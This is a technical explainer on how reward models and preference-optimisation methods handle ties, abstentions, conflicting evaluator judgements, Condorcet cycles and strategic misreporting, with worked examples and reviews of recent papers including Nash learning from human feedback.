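A Bradley–Terry model trained on her choices would learn a gap of 0.90 points from the conflicting pair. It would learn a gap from the other pair that keeps growing as more data is collected, even though X is better by the same average amount in both pairs. The learned gap partly measures how well her values agree with each other, so it will mislead a designer who treats it as a measure of quality. An evaluator whose answers keep changing may see almost no difference between two responses, or she may see two large differences that favor opposite responses.

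The small-improvement test also works with forced choices if one person answers the same question repeatedly. If X is 1 point more useful than Y but 1 point less safe, the person chooses X half the time. Improving X by 0.1 in both usefulness and safety raises that to 69 per cent. Someone who values X and Y exactly equally also chooses X half the time at first, but the same improvement raises her rate to 100 per cent.

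Benavoli and colleagues conclude that current alignment procedures are flawed from the start because they force these choices. Their mathematics supports a narrower claim, that a consistent person with two utilities will look unreliable if the weight she gives each one wavers. Other plausible mechanisms have the same effect. The paper doesn't measure how often real evaluators are in this position. Its central prediction could be tested by having the same people rate usefulness and safety separately and also compare the pairs several times. Their choices should waver most where the two ratings favor different responses.

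Forced choices have some value because a rate of 71 per cent shows which way she leans, and a form that records only "can't compare" loses that information. The designer can record both answers by letting her decline and then asking which response she would choose if she had to.

### Four ways to train on a pair without a winner

The simplest way to handle a tie is to discard the pair. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the developers of Llama 3 left out pairs with similar responses, and that the developers of Qwen2 trained only on the responses that a reward model scored highest and lowest. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) adds that the Llama team had people grade their preferences on four levels, from "significantly better" to "marginally better", then merged the top two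 levels and discarded the rest.

Alternatively, the designer can keep the pair with a half-and-half label, as Christiano and colleagues did. With d for the reward difference, the loss is:

Loss for a tie = −½ log σ(d) − ½ log σ(−d)

The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the rewards are equal. It rises to 0.81 at a difference of one point and 1.13 at two, so training pulls the rewards together. Liu, Pan and colleagues extend the idea to finer grades, such as a label of 0.75 for "slightly better". They suggest telling evaluators that "slightly better" means 75 per cent of the population would prefer the response.

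Their method assumes that the labels average out to the true share of the population that prefers the first response. If that share is 80 per cent, then 60 per cent wins and 40 per cent ties would satisfy the assumption, counting each tie as half a win, because 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. But evaluators may not use the tie button in this proportion.

Another option is to add a margin to the loss, making it −log σ(d − m), where d is the preferred response's lead in score and m is the lead the designer wants it to have. When d is 1, the loss is 0.31 with no margin and 0.69 with a margin of 1. Using a smaller m for slight preferences stops the model from exaggerating them. But one response must still be labeled as preferred, so on a real tie the model learns from an arbitrary choice, although a smaller margin weakens the effect.

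The remaining option is to treat a tie as an outcome in its own right, with its own probability.

### Two models of how ties arise

In the Bradley–Terry model, an evaluator can be thought of as seeing the true difference d plus a random error, and choosing the first response if the total is above zero. If the error follows the logistic distribution, she does so with probability σ(d). Rao and Kupper proposed in 1967 that people also have a threshold of perception, α. An evaluator picks a response only if its perceived lead exceeds α, and otherwise she declares a tie:

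P(first preferred) = σ(d − α)

P(second preferred) = σ(−d − α)

P(tie) = 1 − P(first preferred) − P(second preferred)

The formulas are easier to calculate with strengths. Let a and b be the strengths of the two responses, each equal to e raised to its reward, and let ν = e^α. Then:

P(first preferred) = a / (a + νb)

P(second preferred) = b / (b + νa)

P(tie) = (ν² − 1)ab / ((a + νb)(b + νa))

With a threshold of ν = 2, which is 0.69 points on the reward scale, a response has a one-third chance each of winning, losing and tying against another of equal strength. If the two strengths are 4 and 1, the stronger response wins with probability 2/3, loses with probability 1/9 and ties with probability 2/9. When ν = 1, the threshold is zero on the reward scale and the formulas reduce to Bradley–Terry.

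Davidson's model of 1970 starts from a different requirement, that wins and losses should stand in the same ratio as the strengths. It makes the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of preference:

P(first preferred) = a / (a + b + 2ν√(ab))

P(tie) = 2ν√(ab) / (a + b + 2ν√(ab))

Setting ν to ½ again gives each outcome a probability of one third when the strengths are equal. At 4 to 1, the models' predictions differ, and the difference determines the result of training an ordinary Bradley–Terry model on such data. The true gap in the table is log 4, or 1.39 points.

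| Strengths of 4 to 1 | Rao–Kupper, ν = 2 | Davidson, ν = ½ |
|---|---|---|
| First preferred | 67% | 57% |
| Second preferred | 11% | 14% |
| Tie | 22% | 29% |
| Wins for each loss | 6 | 4 |
| Gap learned if ties are discarded | 1.79 | 1.39 |
| Gap learned if ties count as half and half | 1.25 | 0.92 |

If people follow the Rao–Kupper model, discarding ties exaggerates the gap between two responses, because the people who still choose mostly saw a clear lead. If they follow Davidson's model, discarding ties leaves the gap unchanged. Counting each tie as half a win for each response shrinks the gap under both models.

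With many evaluators per pair, a designer can check which model fits better by seeing which of two ratios stays steadier as the pairs become more one-sided. Under Rao–Kupper, the share of ties divided by the product of the shares of wins and losses is the same for every pair, here 3. Under Davidson, the squared tie share divided by that product is constant, here 1.

The models also differ in how strongly a tie pulls two rewards together. A tie has the same effect on the rewards as one win and one loss in the Rao–Kupper model, and as half a win and half a loss in Davidson's.

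### What the experiments found

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, applied the Rao–Kupper model to language models. They prove that if people who see a tie toss a coin, Bradley–Terry training shrinks every gap, as in the 1.25 above. The gap shrinks by at most 0.22 points at a threshold of 2 and 0.96 at a threshold of 5. The measured benefit of modeling ties was much smaller than these limits. In a simulation with known rewards, the tie-aware model's average error was lower than the Bradley–Terry model's by 0.021 points at a threshold of 2 and 0.035 at a threshold of 10.

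They also propose correcting for the lack of ties in existing datasets with a margin that changes as the model learns. They tested this on Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a public set of more than 160,000 comparisons, using direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. For a model with 160 million parameters, accuracy on test pairs rose from 53.3 per cent with plain DPO to 60.4 per cent with a threshold of 5. A model with 2.8 billion parameters beat its plain DPO counterpart in 55.8 per cent of decided comparisons with Llama 3 as judge and 53.7 per cent with Qwen2.

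The algorithm may have produced these gains by making the models learn faster during a short training run, rather than by measuring preferences better. As written, it enlarges the model's gap before computing the loss, which could speed up learning, but a fully trained model would compensate by learning a smaller gap. In the example with strengths of 4 to 1, it would learn a gap of 1.13 points, further from the true 1.39 than the 1.25 learned without the correction.

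Liu, Ge and Zhu lacked human data with ties, so they then asked the two large models which pairs in HH-RLHF were equally good. Llama 3 marked 847 pairs and Qwen2 marked 3,553, so the number of ties depended heavily on the judge. The tie-aware version of DPO did better against plain DPO as the share of tied pairs grew, and won clearly when every pair was tied. That last comparison favours the tie-aware version, because plain DPO needs a winner for every pair and so was learning from choices that were close to arbitrary. The result shows that training on arbitrary winners does harm, but it is weaker evidence that a model learns anything from ties.

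In a more demanding test, Chen and colleagues had a model produce 32 translations of each sentence and scored them automatically. They paired the best translation with the worst as a clear preference, and paired the two closest in score as a tie. Adding the tied pairs to the training data for plain DPO, with the slightly higher-scoring translation as the winner, made translations worse at almost every distance from the reference model. The same happened with summaries, where about 15 per cent of the pairs were ties. When the researchers replaced the Bradley–Terry model with the Rao–Kupper or Davidson model, they could add ties without this loss.

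Ties also kept the policy closer to the reference model because, under ideal DPO training, a pair that people split evenly leaves the ratio between the two responses unchanged. If the reference model produces X nine times as often as Y, a policy trained on a tie between them still does so, rather than producing both equally often.

Other work suggests that close pairs are worth keeping. Liu, Pan and colleagues held the number of training pairs fixed and found that replacing some of the clear pairs with ties improved the reward model. Christiano and colleagues had earlier noted that ties carry significant information as long as they are not too common. *From Individual to Common* (2026) reports that language models trained on pairs with only subtle differences did better than those trained on pairs with obvious gaps in quality.

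One possible reason is that ties show a model what does not matter. If two answers are equally good and only one uses bullet points, a tie pushes the value of bullet points towards zero, while discarding the pair teaches the model nothing about them. *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a post by researchers about their own conference paper, argues that ties shrink the weight on such incidental features in general, but accepts that this takes the model no further than the evaluators' best judgement. Training on ties can also do harm, because if evaluators overlook a dosing error and call two answers equal, the model learns that the error doesn't matter.

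*When Labelers Stay Silent*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, describes a method that lets evaluators stay silent when they can't tell two responses apart. The method sorts these ties into "both good" and "both bad" and models them during training. Models trained on the judgments of small AI evaluators that could stay silent were reportedly better aligned than models trained on those of large AI evaluators or human experts who had to choose. The comparison changes both the evaluator and whether silence was allowed, so it doesn't show that small models judge better than experts. Experts who could also declare ties might do better still.

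It is useful to record whether tied answers are both good or both bad. Comparisons determine only the differences between rewards, so two excellent answers can produce the same tie as two dangerous ones. A designer who records "both bad" can train the policy to avoid both answers.

### When silence depends on difficulty

Discarding unanswered comparisons would be harmless if evaluators skipped them at random, for example because their shift ended. But some forms let people skip the cases they find hard. Totakura and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations*, asked people to sort 3,000 consumer complaints into six categories, such as mortgages or student loans, and let them enter 0 if they weren't sure. Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan (2026), in *Risk-optimal active learning with informative abstention*, reuse these answers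 and note that people may decline to label ambiguous cases and experts may find the available information insufficient.

The same can happen with comparisons. If evaluators mostly decline the hard pairs and the dataset omits those non-answers, it contains too few hard pairs, so the reward model learns mainly from easy pairs and has to extrapolate to hard ones. The remaining answers to hard pairs also come only from people who felt able to choose, which can make agreement look higher than it is.

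The headache example shows how much this can matter. Suppose evaluators 3 and 4 lean towards Y but are torn, and the form lets them say so. Evaluators 1 and 2 still choose X, and evaluator 5 still chooses Y. The same five people then produce these results:

| Treatment of evaluators 3 and 4 | Count for X | Count for Y | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force a choice, and both pick Y | 2 | 3 | Y leads by 0.41 |
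| Discard their answers | 2 | 1 | X leads by 0.69 |
| Half-and-half labels | 3 | 2 | X leads by 0.41 |
| Rao–Kupper with ν = 2 | 2, plus two ties | 1, plus two ties | X leads by 0.43 |

Letting people decline reverses the majority here because everyone who hesitated leaned the same way. The designer can't correct this using the silent answers alone, because they don't show which way evaluators 3 and 4 leaned. A follow-up question would provide that information.

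If people abstain mostly on borderline cases, an abstention suggests that a case is borderline. Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan use this in a method for choosing which items to send to people next. They tested it by replaying recorded abstentions, using the correct category wherever a person had answered. It made fewer errors than a method based solely on how likely people are to answer, but only at the two largest budgets. At the smallest budget, asking about the items on which the classifier was least certain worked better.

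Their method assumes that whether someone answers may depend on the text but, for a given text, not on what the answer would be. Preference data could easily violate this. An evaluator who thinks X is better may skip the pair to avoid going on record as approving a medical dose, while evaluators who prefer Y have no such worry and answer. The recorded choices are then skewed towards Y, and collecting more data in the same way will not correct this.

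### Why a tie model can't represent being torn

Both tie models give each response a single strength, and they make ties less likely as the strengths of two responses move apart. If many evaluators say they can't choose between X and Y, a model that counts their answers as ties gives X and Y similar strengths.

That conclusion predicts the wrong answers to other comparisons. A torn evaluator might see X improve to X+ and then to X++, notice and prefer each improvement, and still have no preference between any of the three and Y. If, random error aside, she notices only differences above some threshold, then X++ must be more than two thresholds better than X. But the ties with Y require Y to be within one threshold of both X and X++, which is impossible. Raising the threshold doesn't help, because the model would then predict ties between versions of X that she can easily tell apart.

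Treating her answer as a tie also assigns her a rate of exchange that she said she didn't have. The reward model learns that the extra safety of Y is worth exactly as much as the extra usefulness of X, and applies that rate to other medical questions. Under DPO, a tie preserves the reference model's ratio between the probabilities of X and Y, so whether users get a dose depends on what the reference model already tended to do.

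How much harm comes from recording a torn judgement as a tie depends on the choice. Wang contrasts Sartre's student with someone choosing between Lisbon and Barcelona for a holiday, who could reasonably toss a coin. A torn judgement about two writing styles is similar to the holiday choice, so recording it as a tie does little damage. The designer should record a torn judgement about medical safety separately from ties and ask the evaluator which response is better on each criterion. Those answers can be used to learn several utilities instead of one, and they identify the pairs on which a policy may need to defer to a human.

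## What a single reward learns from conflicting comparisons

Evaluators may disagree even if each of them answers every pair without hesitating. The five evaluators in the headache example hold two rankings, and a reward model with one score per response can reproduce at most one of them. Training still produces a ranking, and under certain conditions a theorem identifies it.

### Training ranks responses by Borda count

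Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model trained with Bradley–Terry scores one response above another exactly when the first has the higher Borda count. The theorem assumes unlimited data spread evenly over all pairs and a reward model that can give each response any score.

The proof starts from the point where the loss is lowest. There, a tiny change in one response's score makes no difference to the loss, and for Bradley–Terry training this means that, for each response:

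sum of predicted win rates against the others = sum of observed win rates against the others

If the trained model scores X above Y, it gives X a better chance than Y of beating any third response, and a more than even chance of beating Y. X's predicted win rates therefore have the higher sum. Since each response's predicted and observed sums are equal, X's observed win rates also have the higher sum, which is what the Borda count measures. Equal scores likewise give equal sums, so ranking responses by score always matches ranking them by Borda count. This still holds if the designer adds a penalty on large scores, which is necessary for some datasets because the scores would otherwise grow without limit.

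In the headache example, X wins 7 of its 10 comparisons, Y wins 6 and Z wins 2. The scores that reproduce these totals put X 0.31 points above Y, and Y 1.24 points above Z.

| Pair | Evaluators who prefer the first | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| X against Z | 100% | 82% |
| X against Y | 40% | 58% |
| Y against Z | 60% | 78% |

Every prediction is wrong by 18 points, but the errors cancel in each response's total wins. The model gives X a 58 per cent chance against Y, although 60 per cent of the evaluators prefer Y. If the reference model produces the three responses equally often and τ is 0.1, the best policy produces X about 95 per cent of the time.

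X scores higher than Y only because Z is included, even though nobody ranks Z first. The comparisons of X and Y alone would put Y ahead by 0.41 points, but X beats Z five times, while Y beats Z only three times. The scores also depend on the number of judgements per pair. If the designer collected twice as many judgements on X and Y as on each of the other pairs, in the same proportions, X and Y would get equal scores, and with any more, Y would lead. So the designer can change the winner by choosing which responses to include and how often to compare each pair, without any evaluator changing her mind.

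### Keeping every label or only the majority's

Some datasets contain one merged label per pair, as the earlier releases of MultiPref and HelpSteer2 did. Merging changes what the reward model learns.

When evaluators split 60 to 40 on a pair, the minority's labels keep the gap between the two scores at 0.41 points. If the designer keeps only the majority label, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so the growth has to be stopped by something other than the labels, such as a penalty on large scores or an early end to training. A pair that split five evaluators three to two also gets the same label as a pair on which all five agreed, so the model can't learn from the labels which pair was contested.

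Merging also reverses the result in the headache example. The majority labels are Y over X, Y over Z and X over Z, and scores in the order Y, X, Z fit all three. Two teams could therefore start from the same fifteen judgements and train policies that favour opposite answers because only one of them took a majority vote before training.

Many datasets have only one evaluator per pair. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) cites a 2025 result by Xiao and colleagues that training on such data respects majorities and Condorcet winners. But a single judgement is a poor guide to the majority on a contested pair. If the population splits 60 to 40, that judgement reflects the minority view 40 per cent of the time.

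### Strength of feeling disappears

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' comparisons. Most customers come from richer families and prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. This helps the majority slightly but harms the students who need the grant to afford college.

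Suppose 80 per cent of customers gain 1 point each from the other content, and the remaining 20 per cent gain 10 points each from the grant information. The average gain per customer is 0.8 points from the other content and 2 from the grant information. The comparisons split 80 to 20 against the grant, which gives the other content a lead of 1.39 points in the learned reward. If the reference model produces both kinds of content equally often and τ is 0.1, the best policy mentions the grant about once in a million answers. The result would be the same if the grant information were worth 1,000 points to each low-income student, because a comparison records only which option a person prefers.

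Collecting more comparisons wouldn't help, as Siththaranjan and colleagues prove with two cases in which one response is worth 0 to everyone. In the first case, the other response is worth 3 to half the evaluators and −1 to the rest, for an average of 1. In the second, it is worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest, for an average of −1. Evaluators split evenly in both cases, so no method that uses only the comparisons can identify the response with the higher average in both.

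A response's Borda count is the share of all responses that an evaluator considers worse, averaged over all evaluators. It reflects rank rather than strength of preference, so a strong preference counts for more than a mild one only if other responses rank between the two options. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that this also has advantages, since a small group with extreme preferences could decide the outcome if responses were ranked by average utility.

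The two methods give the same order when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response, independently of the others. Ordinary inconsistency among evaluators may fit that description. The orders can differ when some responses divide people more than others, as in a simulation from the same paper. The options are the numbers from 0 to 1. An option below 0.8 is worth its own number to everyone, while an option of 0.8 or more is worth twice its number to half the evaluators and nothing to the rest. Average value rises across the whole range, but the Borda count falls from almost 0.90 just below 0.8 to 0.55 at 1. The trained reward closely followed the Borda count.

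Training on comparisons can fail to rank the response with the highest average value first, even when the majority prefers the response with the higher average in every pair. Suppose 60 per cent of users value response E at 10 and the rest value it at 0. Response F is worth 3 to 90 per cent of users and 1 to the rest, and response G is worth 2 to everyone. E has the highest average, at 6, and beats both of the others by 60 to 40. But F beats G by 90 to 10, so F's average win rate is 65 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for E, and training puts F first.

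### What trained reward models do with contested pairs

The theorem describes ideal training, and real reward models can behave differently. Zhang and colleagues, who listed the causes of disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, also tested reward models on the pairs where evaluators disagreed. The gap between the two responses' scores was about as large as on pairs where evaluators agreed, even when the training data included every evaluator's label. Keeping all the labels was therefore not enough to make the gaps small on contested pairs. One possible reason, suggested by the headache example, is that each score has to fit several comparisons at once. In that example, the fitted model gives Y a 78 per cent chance of being preferred to Z, although the evaluators split 60 to 40.

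Siththaranjan and colleagues studied reward models trained on labels made under two conflicting instructions. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, evaluators judged some pairs of responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. A reward model trained on the original labels could infer from the prompt which instruction applied, because most prompts in the harmlessness data were attempts to provoke bad behaviour. To remove this cue, the researchers used GPT-3.5 to relabel a random half of the data under the opposite instruction. They tested three reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer.

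| Labels used in training | Scores the harmful answer above the safe one | Picks the answer that people found more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The model trained on both kinds of label kept most of its accuracy on helpfulness but ranked the harmful answer first on a quarter of the jailbreaks. These figures measure the reward models' scores, not the answers of a chatbot trained on them. GPT-3.5 is also an imperfect substitute for the original evaluators because, given the same instruction, it matched their labels only 63 per cent of the time.

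The relabelling was necessary because the original prompts revealed the context. Prompts to the college chatbot could do the same. If students mention their family's income, a reward model can learn to score the grant information highly for those who need it. A designer who has recorded which instruction each evaluator followed can also train a separate reward model for each instruction and decide openly how to combine the scores.

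### When training reverses a unanimous preference

If the reward model can give each response any score, and every evaluator ranks every response, training never reverses a preference that everyone shares. Suppose everyone prefers X to Z. Anyone who prefers Z to some third response must also prefer X to it, so X wins at least as often as Z against every third response. X also wins every comparison with Z. X therefore has a higher Borda count than Z and gets a higher score.

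In real reward models, the scores can't be set independently. A typical model turns the text into a list of numbers, called features, multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, so changing one weight changes the scores of many responses. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that with linear rewards of this kind, training on some datasets can reverse a unanimous preference. This holds for a broad class of losses, including the Bradley–Terry loss. The trained reward can also contradict majority preferences even when another linear reward would have matched all of them.

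The example below follows their proof, with invented names for the features. Three evaluators score a response by adding its detail and its accuracy. Two others care only about brevity, so their score is minus the amount of detail. The numbers are relative to response C.

| Response | Detail | Accuracy | Score from three evaluators | Score from two evaluators | Trained reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
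| A | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 0.54 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.27 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.03 |

The designer trains the model on comparisons of A, B and C, and the evaluators split three to two on every pair. The best fit scores A 0.27 higher than B, and B 0.27 higher than C. A and B differ only by one point of detail, so the weight on detail is 0.27 per point. B has one more point of detail than C and one more point of accuracy, but it also leads by only 0.27, so the weight on accuracy is zero. D, which was not in the training comparisons, is slightly shorter and slightly more accurate than C. All five evaluators prefer D to C, but the model scores D lower.

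Nobody compared C and D during training here, but including such a comparison does not always fix the problem. Ge and colleagues add a near-copy of each response to the data, so every disputed comparison appears four times. These comparisons keep the weights close to their old values. A response and its near-copy differ so little that ranking them wrongly hardly changes the loss.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, compare training to spending a limited budget. When evaluators disagree, large gaps between scores increase the loss, which limits how large the weights can grow. Training puts the available weight where it reduces the loss most, usually on common kinds of comparison and on large differences between responses.

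A fixed budget can cause a reversal even with a single evaluator. Suppose she counts accuracy twice as heavily as detail. Response P has one point more detail than Q and the same accuracy, while response R has 0.1 points less detail than Q and 0.1 points more accuracy. She ranks them P, R, Q. The budget requires the squares of the model's two weights to add up to 1. Weights in the same 2:1 ratio as hers give a total loss of 1.68 over the three pairs. The best weights are about 1.00 for detail and 0.05 for accuracy, with a loss of 1.34, and they rank Q above R. Any weights that rank R above Q have a loss of at least 1.49. The best weights reduce the total loss by fitting the two comparisons with P better, where the differences are large, but they get the close comparison between R and Q wrong. Without the budget, scaling up her own weights would push the loss towards zero and preserve her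 ranking.

Unanimity can also fail with more flexible rewards. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for rewards that are polynomials of the features, whatever fixed degree the designer chooses. In their construction, two evaluators care only about one feature, a third cares only about another, and all three agree on just one pair of responses. The construction needs eight responses for polynomials of degree 2 and fourteen for degree 3. A similar proof covers small neural networks with one hidden layer, a fixed number of units and a limit on the size of the weights. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the problem extends to deeper networks and to transformers, the architecture behind today's language models.

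These proofs first fix how flexible the reward is, then construct a dataset on which it fails. A designer who already has a dataset could instead choose a reward flexible enough to give each response in it a separate score. Unanimity would then hold for those responses, though not necessarily for new ones.

The designer can also change the data. For linear rewards, each comparison can be drawn as an arrow from one response to the other in the space of features. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that training respects every unanimous preference, even on pairs that nobody compared, if the arrows have the same length and point in all directions equally often, and at least two evaluators weigh the features differently. In the example with A, B and C, the responses in every comparison differed in detail and differed by the same amount or less in accuracy, and no arrow pointed in the direction from C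 to D.

Covering all directions isn't enough if the difference vectors vary in length, as another counterexample shows. The designer can equalise the lengths by rescaling the vectors before computing the loss. Missing directions are harder to fix, and may require giving some comparisons more weight or collecting new ones. The proof also assumes that the comparisons cover every direction continuously, and it doesn't establish how many comparisons a real dataset would need.

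Even under these ideal conditions, training can contradict the majority. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this is always a fault. If two groups of evaluators weigh the features differently, following the majority means switching entirely from one group's weights to the other's when the second group's share passes 50 per cent. A designer may prefer weights between the two.

These results show that reversals are possible but don't measure how often they happen in deployed reward models. Unanimity also becomes rare as evaluators are added, but it matters more when the "evaluators" are a few written principles, the case that interests Hollender and Kraiczy. A response that is both less helpful and more toxic than another could then get the higher reward.

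### Majorities that run in a circle

Majority preferences can also conflict with each other by forming a Condorcet cycle, for example when majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. No reward can match all three preferences, because it would have to score X above Y, Y above Z and Z above X. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that if no pair is tied, some reward matches the majority on every pair if and only if there is no cycle. Without a cycle, the majority preferences form a ranking, and any scores in that order match them.

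Training may not find a reward that agrees with every majority, even when one exists. The headache example has no cycle, and scores of 2 for Y, 1 for X and 0 for Z would agree with every majority. Bradley–Terry training on all the labels still puts X first.

Liu and colleagues studied how common cycles are. For three responses, which people can rank in six ways, they chose at random what share of the population held each ranking, and about 6 per cent of these mixtures produced a cycle. When at least three evaluators each rank the responses at random, the chance of at least one cycle approaches certainty exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. The same is true if some responses are more likely than others to rank highly, as long as these advantages stay within fixed limits.

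They conclude that a reward model can't accurately capture human preferences. This is correct if accuracy means matching every majority preference, but a single cycle among the responses is enough to fail that standard. If three evaluators rank responses at random, their majority preferences form a cycle on any given three responses one time in 18. Twenty responses contain 1,140 sets of three, so on average only about 63 would be cyclic. Real evaluators also share many judgements, as all five do about X and Z, which should make cycles rarer.

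When majority preferences form a cycle, the reward can fail to capture any of them. In the earlier example, evaluators prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, each by two to one. The Borda counts are equal, so training gives all three responses the same score, and the learned reward predicts an even split on every pair.

Dong and colleagues use this case to study how finely a reward model distinguishes responses. They prove that its excess loss, compared with a model that predicts the true split on every pair, is exactly the sum of an embedding loss and an agreement cost. The embedding loss comes from treating different responses as identical. The agreement cost arises when the model distinguishes the responses but no set of scores can reproduce the splits between them. If the features don't distinguish X from Z, the excess loss in the cycle is 0.057 per pair, all of it embedding loss. If the features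 distinguish all three responses, the excess is the same size but is all agreement cost.

Dong and colleagues also tested this on artificial data and on real preferences, including ratings of jokes and rankings of sushi. As they gave the reward more features, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. The sum of the two was often lowest at an intermediate number of features, so they conclude that the richest representation may not be the best.

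The division into two parts does not by itself support that conclusion. A model that can distinguish X from Z can still give them the same score. If its scores are otherwise unrestricted and training is complete, extra features can't raise the lowest achievable loss. An increase in the total must therefore have another cause, such as limits on the scores or incomplete training. The results do show that a designer can't expect a larger reward model to remove a real conflict between majorities. Better features can help the model detect the conflict, but it still can't represent the conflict with one score per response.

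### Why evaluators might misreport their preferences

Because training follows the Borda count, an evaluator can sometimes get a better result by giving a false answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues take this point from voting theory, where it is a well-known weakness of the Borda count. In the headache example, evaluators 3, 4 and 5 want Y to win, but X comes first. They already prefer Y to both other responses, so they can't give it more wins, but they can take wins away from X by claiming to prefer Z, the padded version, to X.

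| Evaluators who falsely prefer Z to X | Wins for X | Wins for Y | Wins for Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| One | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Two | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Three | 4 | 6 | 5 |

X and Y tie if one evaluator answers falsely, and Y leads by 0.27 points if two do. If all three do, Z also overtakes X, and the reward model learns to prefer padding that all five evaluators dislike. Requiring Pareto optimality on the recorded judgements would not prevent this, because those judgements no longer show that everyone prefers X to Z.

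Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the incentive exists but do not measure whether evaluators act on it. Paid evaluators who see a few unrelated pairs probably lack both a motive to lie and the rough knowledge of other people's answers that a useful lie requires. The risk is greater when a product learns from its own users, some of whom care about the result and can coordinate.

Asking people how strongly they feel would help the low-income students in the college example, but it would also give people another way to misreport. A customer who gains 1 point from the other content could claim to gain 20. If all the richer customers did this, the other content would again have the higher average, 16 points to 2.

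## Choosing a rule for merging preferences into one policy

A developer who ships one policy has to settle the conflict between evaluators 1 and 2, who want it to give the ibuprofen dose, and evaluators 3, 4 and 5, who want it to send the user to a pharmacist. Standard reward training settles it by Borda count and favours X. Other rules favour Y, mix the two answers, or need information that the comparisons don't contain.

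| Rule | Aim | Data needed | Headache example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward training | The highest Borda count | Anonymous comparisons | X |
| Maximal lottery | A policy that no rival beats in a majority vote | Anonymous comparisons | Y |
| Average utility | The highest average benefit | Comparisons linked to people or types, or ratings of strength | Depends on how strongly people feel |
| Worst-off group | The highest benefit for the group that gets least | Groups, with benefits on a common scale | Depends on the scale |
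| Proportional rule | Each group's favourite, as often as the group's share | The size and favourite of each group | Y 60%, X 40% |

### A contest between two policies

A lottery, in social choice theory, is a set of probabilities over the options. A policy that gives X 40 per cent of the time and Y 60 per cent of the time is a lottery over responses. To find the maximal lottery, imagine a contest in which two policies each answer the same prompt and a randomly chosen evaluator picks the answer she prefers. A maximal lottery is a policy that wins at least half the time against every possible opponent:

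choose π to maximise the lowest value, over all opponents π′, of P(π preferred to π′)

When both sides play such a policy, neither can gain by changing its own answers. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium. Nash learning from human feedback trains a language model towards this equilibrium. It replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses and predicts the share of people who prefer one to the other. Unlike a single score per response, a preference model can represent all three splits in the headache example exactly.

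A policy that always gives Y wins 60 per cent of contests against X, 60 per cent against Z and 50 per cent against itself. Any policy that sometimes gives X or Z loses to the always-Y policy more than half the time. The maximal lottery therefore always gives Y.

In a three-way cycle, where evaluators prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, each by two to one, every response loses to one of the others. If a policy gives X more often than the others, an opponent can beat it on average by always giving Z. Only a policy that gives all three equally often cannot be beaten this way.

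Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested both cases on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. They trained it on 2,048 synthetic comparisons, then asked for its favourite colour. With the five rankings from the headache example, the model chose the colour in X's position almost every time after standard training, and the colour in Y's position after a form of Nash learning. When they removed the colour in Z's position, the choice switched to Y's colour under standard training but did not change under Nash learning. On the cycle, the model chose each colour about a third of the time after Nash learning, and settled on one arbitrary colour after standard training. The runs confirm the arithmetic, but only on one prompt with three one-word answers, a much simpler task than giving medical advice in full paragraphs.

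Ties are easy to handle here because each counts as half a win for each side. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that forcing evaluators to choose leads to the same lottery, provided that indifferent evaluators pick either response equally often. That condition would fail if they tended to pick the first response, so the order of presentation has to be random.

### When training keeps several answers

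Liu and colleagues also worked out when Nash learning produces a mixture of responses. They assume that no two responses are exactly tied and that the penalty for drifting from the reference model is close to zero. Under these assumptions, Nash learning settles on one response if there is a Condorcet winner and mixes at least three if there isn't. Standard reward training, run to its optimum, tends to collapse to a single response in either case.

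Liu and colleagues also prove that a Condorcet winner becomes unlikely as the number of responses grows, if evaluators rank responses at random and no response has too large an advantage. With three evaluators, the chance is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of responses, so a hundred times as many responses make a Condorcet winner about a tenth as likely. They conclude that Nash learning can preserve minority preferences.

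That conclusion fails whenever a Condorcet winner exists, as in the headache example, where Nash learning puts no probability on the answer preferred by the two evaluators who want a dose.

Even when the maximal lottery mixes several responses, their shares don't follow the number of evaluators who favour each one. Suppose one evaluator ranks the responses X, Y, Z, two rank them Y, Z, X, and two rank them Z, X, Y. X beats Y by 3 to 2, Y beats Z by 3 to 2, and Z beats X by 4 to 1. In a three-way cycle like this, the maximal lottery gives each response a share proportional to the winning margin between the other two. Y therefore gets 60 per cent, and X and Z get 20 per cent each, although Y and Z are each ranked first by two evaluators.

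### What average utility needs

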